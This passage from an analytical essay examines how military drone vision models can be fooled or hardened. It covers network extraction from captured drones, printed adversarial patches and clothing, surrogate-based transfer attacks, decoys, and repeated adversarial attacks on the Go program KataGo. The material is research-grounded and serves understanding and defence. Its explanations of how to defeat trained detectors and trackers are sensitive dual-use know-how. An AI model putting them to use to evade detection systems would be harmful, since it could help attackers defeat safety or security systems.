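It is unclear whether Ukraine can do any of this. Its officials have described the terrain images and the code, but do not seem to have said publicly whether they extracted the network or ran it. An intact, unencrypted module presumably contains the network, since the drone could not recognise anything without it. But engineers often compile a network for a particular chip, and getting the gradient from the compiled version may take extra work, even for someone who can run it.

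The module may also hold only part of the weapon's logic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* suggests that the Jetson found in Russia's S-71M missile could recognise images and pass the results to a separate guidance computer. If so, an attacker could find an image that fools the detector without knowing what the missile does when it has no target. Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin to four Russian weapon families, but weapons with the same computer can run different networks.

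### Encryption, erasure and leaking chips

An owner can make capture less useful by encrypting the network's weights. But a drone that flies alone has to decrypt them itself, so it must carry the key. If the key is built into the computer, investigators cannot get the weights simply by removing the memory chip and reading it. They may still be able to switch the computer on and let it decrypt the network, which would give them grey-box access, enough for a lot of testing.

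A safer design has the launch crew load the key into memory that goes blank when it loses power. A wreck with a dead battery then contains only encrypted data. A captor could still get the key from a drone that comes down intact with its power on, or from whoever holds the keys at the launch site.

Erasing a key is much faster than erasing a network, since a typical key is 32 bytes long and a detector may take up tens of megabytes. But a crash can break the circuit meant to do the erasing, and the owner can't count on the warhead to destroy the evidence. Some of the AI-equipped drones sent against Zaporizhzhia failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, according to Meduza. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* describes a jet-powered Geran-3 that ran out of fuel and landed undamaged in sand. Its body carried the words "greetings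 to Serhii from the engineers", which the Ukrainian researchers took to be a message for Beskrestnov. The Russian engineers evidently expected Ukraine to capture their work.

Small failure rates add up when an owner uses many drones. Suppose that Russia launches 30 a day against Ukraine, all with the same weights, and that erasure or destruction works 99 per cent of the time. Over two weeks, 420 drones come down, and the chance that at least one leaves a readable network is 1 − 0.99⁴²⁰, or about 98.5 per cent. If protection works 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance is still 34 per cent. Ukraine needs only one readable network, because every drone carries the same one. The owner may not know that Ukraine has recovered it, and so may not know that the model needs replacing.

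Encryption also does not hide a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, which depend on the calculation it is doing. Researchers have used these signals to recover parts of a network without reading its memory. In 2024 a team at North Carolina State University reported that it had worked out the structure of networks running on Google's Edge TPU, a commercial chip for small devices, from its electromagnetic emissions. The team recovered the type and size of each layer but not the weights, so an attacker would still have to train a surrogate with the same structure. In 2019 Lejla Batina and colleagues had recovered weights too, but from small networks on simple microcontrollers.

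These experiments used working boards that the researchers could run repeatedly on inputs of their choice. A burnt module from a crash site would be much harder to work with. The experiments are evidence that encrypted storage does not guarantee secrecy, but not that an enemy could easily extract the weights from a well-protected drone.

### A copy without an explanation

Soviet industry took about two years to turn a captured Sidewinder into its own missile. Someone who extracts an unencrypted network can copy it in seconds and run it on fifty new Jetsons, for perhaps a few hundred dollars each. The copies respond exactly like the original and never wear out. The Jetson is also well documented, and according to Calibre Defence, Western companies such as Helsing and Skydio use it too. The researchers who spoke to The Kyiv Independent have had more trouble with other captured electronics,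 finding some components nearly impossible to decipher without information that the manufacturers would not share.

A perfect copy of the network will respond to a photograph on a test bench as the weapon would, but investigators still have to guess what the camera will see from 30 metres up, at speed and in haze. Even the weapon's owner has this problem. Beskrestnov says that Russian channels offer money for videos of drone strikes, and he believes the Russians want the videos so they can analyse how their visual navigation performs.

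Investigators also need time to turn a discovery into something that units can use. Researchers told The Kyiv Independent that they typically need four to six months to develop a working countermeasure, but that Russia can change its drones again in two or three, so Russia may have changed the drone up to three times by the time the countermeasure is ready. A working copy of the network might shorten the search for a weakness, but people still have to make the sheeting and put it round the tanks. The lack of an explanation matters more if the weapon keeps changing. An engineer who knows why a seeker chases heat can make a good guess about the next model, but one who has only an input calculated from one set of weights has no such reason to expect it to work on another.

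Capturing a learned system does more harm to its owner than capturing a hand-coded one if the adversary can read the weights, because the adversary can then find a way to fool the system without understanding it. If the weights stay secret, capturing the hand-coded system probably does more harm. Encryption can protect hand-coded software just as well, but an adversary may soon work out a short rule just by watching the weapon in action.

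## Does a trick that works once keep working?

A flare that drew off one heat-seeking missile would usually draw off the next one of the same type, because both followed the same rule. A trick that fools a trained detector once may not work again. A printed pattern might hide a truck in one video frame but not the next, or fool one company's drone but not another's.

How widely a trick works depends largely on why it works. An optimised pattern exploits the weights of a particular network. A soldier who creeps under a cardboard box exploits the lack of such images in the training data. An inflatable tank looks much the same as a real one on camera, so it can fool hand-coded rules, trained models and people.

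### A Jeep in the desert

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND concluded in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that many attacks meant to hide objects are too hard to design and deploy in military operations. Their tests strongly favoured the attacker. They trained three detectors for aerial images, assumed the attacker had the weights, and optimised printable patterns. Inserting these patterns into image files reduced detection rates to nearly zero.

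The researchers then attached printed patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. At 100 feet (30 metres), the patterns still caused the detectors to report one Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns, and they stopped working. Two of the detectors were not designed for desert, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a pattern.

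Zhang and colleagues were thinking of surveillance aircraft, which might fly at 25,000 feet. To work at such distances, they argued, a pattern might have to be the size of a football field. And even if a pattern hid a moving vehicle in 99 per cent of frames, the detector would still find it every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough for tracking software to follow it. (At 30 frames a second, a hundred frames take 3.3 seconds.)

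Both arguments are weaker against an attack drone, because its view of the pattern gets clearer as it flies towards the target. The drone may first detect the target from too far away for the pattern to matter, but it still has to keep tracking it during the approach. The 3.3-second figure also assumes that successful detections are evenly spaced. If they are clustered, the gaps can be much longer.

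A year before the RAND study, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reported more success from greater heights. Printed patterns on and around three cars lowered the detector's score for the cars by 25 to 85 per cent, depending on the car and the conditions. The cameras were about 40 metres up in one location and 60 in the other.

The two results are compatible because a pattern's effect depends on how many pixels it fills, not on its distance in metres. Suppose a camera 30 metres up takes a picture 1,920 pixels wide that covers 50 metres of ground. A sheet 1.2 metres long, about the size that Du's team laid on car roofs, then spans about 46 pixels. From 120 metres, the same camera covers 200 metres of ground and the sheet spans fewer than 12. A longer lens would restore the detail. A defender who doesn't know what camera and lens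 the enemy uses therefore can't be sure at what distance a pattern will start to work.

Success on image files also doesn't reliably predict which pattern will work best outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compare new digital tests with outdoor measurements that they credit to Du's team. The detector was YOLOv3. In the image files, strips laid around a car cut the detector's score by 86 per cent, and a sheet on the roof cut it by 73 per cent. Outdoors, in the location where both were tried, the roof sheet cut the score by 66 to 80 per cent, but the strips cut it by only 57 per cent in one case and 25 per cent in another. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on exact placement relative to the car, whereas the roof sheet moves with it. Optimising the patterns under simulated rain, snow and fog did not clearly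 help.

Much of the effect may have nothing to do with optimisation. On unaltered image files, the detector's average precision (a standard measure of how accurately it finds objects) was 56 per cent. An optimised roof pattern reduced it to 6 per cent, but in the control test a random pattern of the same size reduced it to 20 per cent. Covering most of the roof with something unusual was therefore enough to cause over two thirds of the drop.

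### Walking, sneaking and opening an umbrella

Clothing is a harder test than a car roof, because it folds and its wearer moves. For *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) printed an optimised pattern on garments and filmed people wearing them with civilian security cameras mounted 3 to 5 metres up. The detector YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 392 of 525 real images (75 per cent). Optimising the pattern clearly mattered here, because in a separate test on rendered figures it hid the wearer from an older detector 90 per cent of the time, against only 13 to 17 per cent for plain white, grey or random clothing.

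The clothing's effect depended on the wearer's movement and the camera angle. The detector found a person in ordinary clothes every time. In the patterned clothes, it found them 9 per cent of the time when they stood still and 8 per cent when they sneaked, but 36 per cent when they walked. Huang and colleagues think that walking hides parts of the pattern and exposes more of the body's ordinary shape. In outdoor tests of two older YOLO models, the clothing had almost no effect from a few angles behind the wearer. In simulation, detection failed close to 100 per cent of the time at ordinary camera angles but only 57 per cent of the time from almost directly overhead.

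Bad visibility helped people wearing an adversarial pattern, partly because the detector also missed more people in ordinary clothes. In simulated sunshine, it missed 6 per cent of people in ordinary clothes and 35 per cent of those wearing a pattern designed to fool YOLOv5. On a clear night, it missed 31 and 67 per cent. A trick tested by day may therefore look stronger after dark than it really is.

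These experiments also cast doubt on RAND's 3.3 seconds, because the failures came in long runs. With DeepSORT, a tracking program that relies on a detector, the longest gap grew from 10 frames to 74 when the simulated person wore the pattern, or about three seconds without a detection at 25 frames a second. The pattern had little effect on a tracker that compares the target's appearance with a stored template instead of running a detector. Its longest gap grew from 6 frames to 8. Two drones with the same detector might therefore respond very differently, depending on the rest of their software.

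The trick can also exploit that surrounding software. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested a patterned umbrella against small drones that follow a person by camera. A trained tracker draws a box around the person, and a hand-coded rule flies the drone forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The umbrella makes the tracker draw a smaller box, as if the person were moving away, so the rule flies the drone closer until someone can catch it with a net gun or it crashes.

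Xie and colleagues' patterned umbrella drew the drone in every time in tests on a drone that they had built and whose tracker weights they had. It also affected three commercial drones, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, whose tracking models they did not have. This is some of the best evidence that an optimised pattern can work outdoors on a product without access to its model. The tests mainly involved drones following someone within 20 metres, and a fast attack drone would give the pattern much less time to work.

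Evidence on full-size vehicles is thinner than the number of papers suggests. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested its printed camouflage on 1:24 scale cars. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected patterns onto physical models fixed to a white board and photographed them with a smartphone. Both papers test whether a pattern still works when photographed by a real camera, but not with mud, vibration or a truck half hidden by a hedge. *VFACamou* (2026), which designs camouflage clothing against person detectors, calls the problem highly challenging under drone reconnaissance because the viewing angle keeps changing and the light varies so much.

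An optimised input can still be robust. MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) describes a 3D-printed turtle that a vision model classified as a rifle even as its makers rotated it through 360 degrees and turned it upside down. Early adversarial examples had been brittle, so the makers optimised this one over many angles and distances. An adversary can do the same for any condition they can simulate, provided they think of it.

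### The same weights in every drone

If a pattern does defeat a detector, it is likely to defeat every copy of it. Suppose ten drones attack a depot and a pattern has a 70 per cent chance of defeating any one of them. If the drones ran ten different networks that failed independently, the pattern would defeat all ten only 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). If they run the same network and see the same scene, it defeats all ten 70 per cent of the time. The pattern stops seven drones on average in both cases, but when the drones share a network, all ten get through 30 per cent of the time.

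Real drones fall somewhere in between. Two drones with identical network weights receive different images if they arrive from different directions, and the tests on clothing show that a pattern may work from the front and fail from behind. An attacker can use this by sending drones from several sides. Identical flare-chasing missiles behave slightly more uniformly than identical networks, because a flare looks much the same from every side.

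An owner could also load different networks onto different drones. Zhang and colleagues examined a related idea, in which the owner trains several models on separate parts of the data and keeps spares in case an enemy steals the one in use. In their test, one model trained on all the data kept 18 per cent accuracy when attacked by someone who lacked its weights. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, kept only 10 to 12 per cent. The owner could avoid this loss by training every network on all the data, but the networks would then probably share more weaknesses.

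### Attacking a stand-in

An adversary who lacks the real system's weights can train a surrogate model to do the same job and optimise a pattern against the surrogate. The attack transfers if the pattern also works on the real system.

The linear detector with 100,000 pixels from the discussion of captured weights shows why a rough surrogate can be enough. An attacker with the real weights could lower its score by 1 by changing every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction. With a surrogate, the attacker gets the direction right for only a fraction $q$ of the pixels. If all the weights are equal in size, the wrong guesses cancel some of the right ones and the score falls by

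$$q-(1-q)=2q-1.$$

A surrogate that is right for only half of the pixels does not lower the score. To bring a score of 0.5 down to zero, it has to be right for 75 per cent of them. If the attacker changes each pixel by 0.03 instead, the score falls three times as far, and 58 per cent is enough. The attacker can therefore make up for a less accurate surrogate by using a more conspicuous pattern.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing different things about a network. Their network correctly classified 73 per cent of small pictures from a public collection with ten categories. An attacker who had the network's weights reduced this to 8 per cent. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the network's design, and who guessed the design wrongly, still reduced it to 18 per cent. Secrecy made little difference in this experiment, but the attack altered individual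 pixels in files, and the attacker's own data were apparently similar to the owner's. When the researchers blurred the attacker's data to imitate a different sensor, accuracy rose only from 18 to 20 per cent.

Transfer rates between larger detectors vary enormously. Huang and colleagues tested patterns made against one detector on several others. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) did the same with altered image files. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tried published attacks on the sign readers in commercial cars, the closest public equivalent to attacking a weapon from an unknown maker.

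| Attack made against | Tried on | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87% | Huang and colleagues |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN, an older and slower design | 4–30% | Huang and colleagues |
| YOLO models | D-DETR, a transformer-based design | 16–62% | Huang and colleagues |
| D-DETR | YOLO models | 74–75% | Huang and colleagues |
| YOLOv8x (image files) | Three detectors of other designs | 74–84% | *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks* |
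| Academic sign readers | Commercial cars | 7% | *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack* |

A pattern transfers best between closely related models, but not reliably. Huang and colleagues made a pattern against YOLOv2, from 2017, and tested it on newer YOLO models. YOLOv8 found only 64 per cent of the people wearing it, while YOLOv12, from 2025, found 92 per cent. The paper also reports 79 per cent success for a YOLOv2 pattern against Faster R-CNN in another test, which is hard to reconcile with the 4 to 30 per cent in the table. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also claims strong transfer between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN. The method used to make the pattern evidently matters a great deal, and the choice of test pictures may too.

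Patterns made for a different task transfer poorly. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patterns designed to fool image classifiers lowered the precision of five object detectors by only three to four points each. Optimising patterns through a real camera from the start may improve transfer. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patterns made this way reduced detectors' confidence by an average of 52 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for patterns made and applied digitally.

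The laboratory figures probably overstate how well a pattern would transfer to an unknown weapon, because the detectors in these tests tend to share training data. All eight detectors tested by Huang and colleagues were first trained on COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs, as were all 21 in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026). The aerial detector that Woo and Lee attacked was also trained first on COCO, then on a public set of aerial images of cars.

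The cars' sign readers are a better guide to cases where this common background is missing, or at least unknown. The attacks had succeeded 52 per cent of the time on average in the papers that introduced them, but 28 of the 30 combinations of attack and commercial system showed no effect. The attacks that did work, however, could work every time. An army that tried thirty published patterns on an enemy drone might find nearly all of them useless but still have one it could rely on.

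Which of these situations applies to a weapon depends on how its maker builds it. A small drone company in a hurry has good reason to download a pretrained YOLO model and train it further on a few thousand pictures of tanks. If several companies on both sides of a war do this, a pattern designed to fool the public model has a fair chance of fooling all of their detectors. A detector from a large arms maker with its own sensors and secret imagery would be harder to fool. This is conjecture, because makers rarely publish what data they train their detectors on.

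A pattern can also spread only so far without anyone understanding it. The trained Go attacker rarely beat programs it had not practised on, but a person who understood the idea behind its attack could adapt that idea to them. A printed pattern usually gives people no such idea to adapt. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that an adversary who can get access often finds it more practical to break into the software around a model than to attack the model mathematically.

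### Somersaults and a cardboard box

Eight US Marines once defeated a person detector without using any mathematics, according to *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by former Pentagon policy analyst Paul Scharre. The detector came from Squad X, a DARPA programme to improve a squad's awareness of its surroundings. Business Insider reports that the engineers spent six days training it with a team of Marines. The Marines then made up a game in which they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected.

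Marines fooled an AI detector that had learned to recognise people walking. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked behind branches from a fir tree. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* explains that the detector missed them because none looked like a person walking. The Marines took a day to work this out, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

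The Marines changed their appearance completely, to something far from anything in the training pictures. They did not need a gradient, which would have helped them find a small change that tipped the network's score. They could guess what the training pictures contained, since they were in them. Someone who had only seen the robot from outside could have made much the same guess, because any collection of pictures of people will mostly show them standing or walking.

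This kind of trick may carry over to other makers' detectors better than an optimised pattern does, because a pattern depends on weights that differ from one network to the next. The box exploits a gap in the training data, and two companies that have never shared data may both lack footage of soldiers in boxes. The box also works from every side and doesn't need to be printed accurately. But it fools only the model. A sentry would be suspicious of a box crossing the road, and the box would still trigger a hand-coded rule that raised the alarm whenever anything larger than a dog moved.

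The story is an anecdote about a prototype, told second-hand by a source whom HotHardware identifies only as "Phil". It includes no count of failed attempts and no test of how the detector performed against Marines who simply walked up to it. It shows that a novel appearance can defeat a trained detector quickly and with few resources, but not how often this happens.

### Decoys that send the right signal

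A decoy can work even if the network has no flaw. If the decoy gives the sensor the same signal as a real target, a detector that reports a target is working as designed.

Russia's raids on Ukraine include unarmed decoy drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly and makes the decoy look like an armed Shahed or Geran on radar. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in these swarms. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A $500,000 missile therefore costs more than 50 times as much as the decoy it is fired at. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone, at $2,500, costs less than a decoy.

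It is unknown whether these decoys fool people or trained models, and the answer may differ from one air-defence unit to another. Sometimes they may fool neither. A crew that knows half the echoes are decoys, but can't tell which, may sensibly fire at all of them. Maurin fought in Ukraine and now runs a company that makes decoys, so he has an interest in their success. Even so, he says plainly that their effect on automated classifiers is his hypothesis and not something he has observed. What he did observe was a deception of people. In January 2025, at the Pokrovsk command post, he made a fake radio call in which he pretended to be in a trench that his side might have lost, and two minutes later Russian soldiers came out of a bunker to check it. (He also points out that a model trained on confirmed decoys could learn to recognise them.)

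On 26 January 2026, a BM-35 attack drone from Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, struck what looked like an F-16 at an airfield near Kropyvnytskyi, about 200 kilometres behind the front. The Croatian newspaper Večernji list reports that the drone's video showed a rubber or wooden dummy with drooping wings and a wrongly shaped air intake, and that Rubicon admitted it was fake. The newspaper does not suggest that a trained model chose the target. If anyone was fooled, it was probably the people who planned the strike or watched the camera feed, but this is uncertain.

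*Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, November 2026) reported mannequins in Russian trenches. It says an AI system could mistake a mannequin for a soldier, but gives no case of this happening. Many Ukrainian drones have human pilots, and a mannequin in a helmet might fool a tired pilot as easily as an AI detector.

Ryan and Singer (2025) write in *The Future of Deception in War* that deception can target the human mind, the machines that people rely on, or both. By their summary, American doctrine normally treats the enemy's sensors only as a channel for getting a false picture to a commander. But drones like those at Zaporizhzhia seem to choose their final target without a person, so a decoy has to fool only the detector. It could be cruder than one meant for people, provided its maker knew which features the detector needed, or it could look nothing like the target,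 as the turtle looked nothing like a rifle.

When the defender doesn't know which detector a weapon uses, the safest choice is a realistic decoy. It requires no surrogate model and no access to the detector's weights, and it should work on any maker's detector that uses the same kind of sensor. A second sensor or a closer look can expose it. A foam drone that looks real on radar may not fool a camera, and an inflatable tank gives off no engine heat unless someone puts a heater inside. Ukraine has an even better option for protecting its working F-16s, because it can use real F-16s that can no longer fly as decoys. The United States supplied some of the grounded aircraft as training airframes. A camera may be unable to distinguish them from F-16s that can fly.

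## Does retraining close the weakness?

A pattern that fools a detector depends on the detector's weights, so the owner can try to defeat the pattern by changing those weights. People who expect learned weapons to be harder to exploit than the heat-seeking missile rely heavily on this argument. Allied ships could tow noisemakers against the German acoustic torpedo until the end of the war, but a company that can retrain a drone's model in days might make a pattern useless before the enemy has printed enough copies. Shaneman and Saab's Nilsson both make similar arguments.

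Retraining works as a defense only if it is quick and removes the weakness. Public evidence on whether it removes the weakness comes mostly from the Go program KataGo, because its developer has retrained it several times against known attacks while researchers kept attacking the new versions.

### A rule for passing and examples for rings

Wang and colleagues fixed KataGo's first flaw, passing too early, without retraining. They added a rule that lets the program pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside territory that is already securely its own. The attacker that had exploited this flaw then lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch weakened the program only slightly, which won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search, and 461 when both used 2,048 search steps per move.

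The researchers could write this rule because the failure was easy to describe. KataGo stopped when it should have played on. The cyclic attack, in which KataGo lets the attacker capture a ring of its stones, is harder to patch. KataGo loses the ring because its network misjudges whether the stones are in danger, and that judgement isn't in a line of code that someone could correct. The project's page *Early adversarial training* calls defending against this attack "non-trivial".

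David Wu, KataGo's developer, used adversarial training, which means retraining a model on examples of attacks. From December 2022, about one in 1,250 of KataGo's practice games started from a position in which the cyclic attack was already under way. The rest were ordinary games, to preserve its normal strength. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games when KataGo used 32 search steps per move, and 6 per cent of 2,000 games when KataGo used no search.

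The researchers then resumed the attacker's training against the retrained program. After another 1,155 GPU-days, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 search steps. It still captured rings, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

### Two more fixes

Wu kept adding examples, including ring positions that players had found online. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked the December 2023 version, which had had a year of this training. The original attacker never beat it, but further training raised the attacker's win rate to 92 per cent. That training used 8 per cent as much computing as the defence had. The new attack differed only slightly from the old one. More search by the defending program lowered the attacker's win rate to 65 per cent at 4,096 steps and 27 per cent at 65,536.

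The same version also lost 91 per cent of games, at 512 search steps, to a new trick that did not involve rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones for no good reason and then needs to take one back. But Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position, and the attacker has arranged the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group of the attacker's stones that should have died survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by the rule. Retraining probably did not create the flaw, since Wu found that older networks also misjudge these positions.

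In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to the training games. By May the ring attack's success rate at 4,096 steps had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift attack won none of 200 games. The researchers then trained another attacker, which builds larger rings, and it won 56 per cent of games against the May version at 65,536 steps.

People could copy these attacks too. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the ring attack against the December 2023 version, according to *Positional adversarial training*. With the larger rings, he beat the same version on his third attempt, even though it was searching eight times as deeply as in the earlier games. He made the gift attack work only when KataGo played without search.

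### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's fixes came months apart and used a small number of examples. Tseng's team tested whether alternating attack and retraining more quickly would exhaust the possible attacks. They started with the original KataGo and cyclic attacker. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, froze it, and trained the attacker against the frozen version.

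With retraining, KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of games against each new attacker at 256 search steps, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. But after the ninth defence, the researchers trained the attacker once more, and it won 42 per cent of games when KataGo used 65,536 search steps. The attacker's entire training used 26 per cent as much computing as KataGo's.

The attackers captured rings in every round, varying their size, their position and the stones inside them. A person who knew how to stop one variant would almost certainly know how to stop them all, because the defense is usually to capture the small group inside the ring in time. KataGo learned to deal with each variant without learning this general defense.

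The researchers also trained two attackers directly against the final version, skipping the versions in between. These won 81 and 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but only 4 and 5 per cent when it used 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore given KataGo real protection against new attackers, as long as it had time to search. One of the two attackers opens by passing several times. *Iterated adversarial training* points out that KataGo, when playing white, could win immediately by passing in reply, but a hand-coded default setting prevents this. Switching the setting off defeats this attacker, though the researchers expect they would then have found another.

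### A different kind of network

The researchers' third defence was to change the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether stones are safe that fails on large rings. Tseng's team replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. According to *Vision transformer*, the new network played about as well as the strongest professionals when given 32,768 search steps, and it won two of three games against professional players.

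The transformer program lost 2.5 per cent of games at 512 steps to the original cyclic attacker, which had never played it. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78 per cent at 65,536 steps. The flaw appeared early in the transformer's training and grew as the program became stronger. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause. They suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may rarely see the positions it misjudges. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

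*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines the two designs against the cyclic attacker, and Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable. In 2026 the KataGo project released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a company that sells game analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That is encouraging, but KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to the cyclic attacker. A proper test needs an attacker trained against the new networks, and nobody appears to have published such a test.

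### Did the attacks get more expensive?

The longer version of the Tseng paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), has most of the figures needed to compare the defences. The table gives the win rate of the best attacker trained against each program and how much further training that attacker needed.

| Program attacked | Attacker's further training (GPU-days) | Wins at 4,096 steps | Wins with more search |
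|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 2,223, from scratch | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 5,114 over all rounds | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 409 | – | 78% at 65,536 |

These figures don't rank the defences precisely, because the researchers stopped training at different points, and the May 2024 attacker was still improving when they stopped. But the figures show that an attacker doesn't have to start from scratch after each fix. The 293 GPU-days, about three days on a hundred graphics processors, went into an attacker that had already learned to beat an earlier version. Attackers that had missed the versions in between needed the most extra compute. A wartime adversary who captured a drone every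 month might therefore keep up with the owner's fixes more easily than one who captured a single drone and saw no later versions.

The figures also support a more favourable view of retraining. Over the nine rounds, the attack used 5,114 GPU-days of compute, 18 times the defence's 282. Tseng and colleagues accept that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they think training on enough different attacks might protect a Go program completely. They also suggest population methods such as PSRO, or a defence that changes while the attacker is still learning. If a military adversary had to use 18 times as much compute as the owner in every round, the owner might be happy to keep retraining.

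That ratio applies only if the owner has the attack to train on. KataGo's defenders could play as many games as they liked against the attacker itself. A drone maker might have only a few blurred videos of vehicles that its drones missed, and may not know what in the footage caused the misses. The adversary can also save an attack for a day when one success matters a lot.

### Changing a rule and changing a network

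When engineers edit a hand-coded rule, they can usually see which cases will change. If they lower the speed threshold of the ship's gun from 50 to 40 metres per second, the gun will respond differently only to objects flying between those speeds. Retraining, by contrast, adjusts weights that many cases share.

Suppose a simple detector adds up the weights of the features it finds in a picture and reports a tank if the total is above zero. A real tank and a decoy share four features, whose weights add up to 0.5. The decoy also has one feature of its own, with a weight of 0.1, and the tank has one with a weight of 0.2. The decoy scores 0.6 and the tank 0.7, so the detector reports both as tanks.

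The owner now trains the detector on pictures of the decoy, to lower its score by 1. Training spreads the correction evenly over the features in the picture, so each of the decoy's five weights falls by 0.2. The tank's score changes by

$$\Delta s_{\text{tank}}=\Delta s_{\text{decoy}}\times\frac{\text{shared features}}{\text{decoy's features}}=-1\times\frac{4}{5}=-0.8.$$

The decoy now scores −0.4, as intended, but the tank scores −0.1 and the detector misses it. Researchers call this forgetting, and Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described a severe form of it in neural networks in 1989.

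The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. If the training pictures include real tanks, retraining can lower the decoy's score through the decoy's own feature alone, and the tank still scores 0.7. But the adversary can then build a decoy with only the four shared features, which scores 0.5 and fools the detector again. Something similar seems to have happened with KataGo, which learned to recognise particular rings and then lost to slightly different ones.

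In Tseng's early experiments, KataGo often became much weaker at normal Go when ordinary games made up 80 per cent or less of the training data. At 95 per cent or more, it learned to resist the attack more slowly. The researchers settled on roughly 90 per cent. Even so, after nine rounds the hardened program lost 66 per cent of its games against the version it had started from, a gap of about 115 rating points, with both using 4,096 steps. The researchers had also simplified KataGo's practice games, which may explain some of this loss.

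Image recognition may be a harder case than Go, which Tseng and colleagues chose partly because playing well doesn't fundamentally conflict with resisting attack. In 2018 Aleksander Madry and colleagues reported that adversarial training lowered an image classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures from about 95 to 87 per cent, and that the classifier still got more than half of the attacked pictures wrong. Peng and colleagues, who retrained game-playing agents against hostile bystanders, argue that an effective defence must balance resistance to the attack against performance on the main task.

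Retraining can introduce new errors even when it raises average accuracy. Suppose an old detector gets 900 of 1,000 test pictures right and its replacement gets 920. The new model may have corrected 20 errors and made no new ones, or it may have corrected 60 and got 40 pictures wrong that the old one got right. Researchers call those 40 cases negative flips. They would matter to a unit that has learned to trust its drones against one kind of vehicle.

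### How long does a wartime update take?

The owner first has to notice that something is wrong. If one vehicle in ten carries the paint pattern that cuts the drones' hit rate from 60 to 30 per cent, the overall hit rate falls only to 57 per cent. The owner would need about 2,100 engagements, or 105 days at 20 a day, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. Someone who watches the videos might spot the pattern much sooner.

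Ukraine has plenty of video to study. In December 2024 Reuters reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that collects feeds from drone crews, had gathered two million hours of footage since 2022. Drones that fly without a radio link, like those recovered around Zaporizhzhia, are harder to learn from because they presumably send back no record of what they detected or missed. This may be one reason Russian channels pay for strike videos.

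Training is probably the quickest step. An engineer can train a small detector further on a few thousand labelled pictures in hours. Collecting and labelling the pictures, testing the model and getting it to the front can take much longer. The Ukrainian researchers estimate that Russia can change its drones in two to three months, but that figure is for whole drones, and neither side seems to have published one for trained models alone. Saab's talk of updates in days and weeks is about a company updating its own aircraft in peacetime. KataGo's first fix took months to have its full effect, although speed was not Wu's main concern.

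Drones already in storage keep the old model, and the old trick still works on them until someone updates them. If an army holds 1,500 of them and uses 30 a day, oldest first, the last outdated drone flies 50 days after the factory switches to the new model. Units could load the new model from a laptop, as engineers did with the X-62A, but they would have to reach every drone. Missiles in sealed containers might keep the old model for years.

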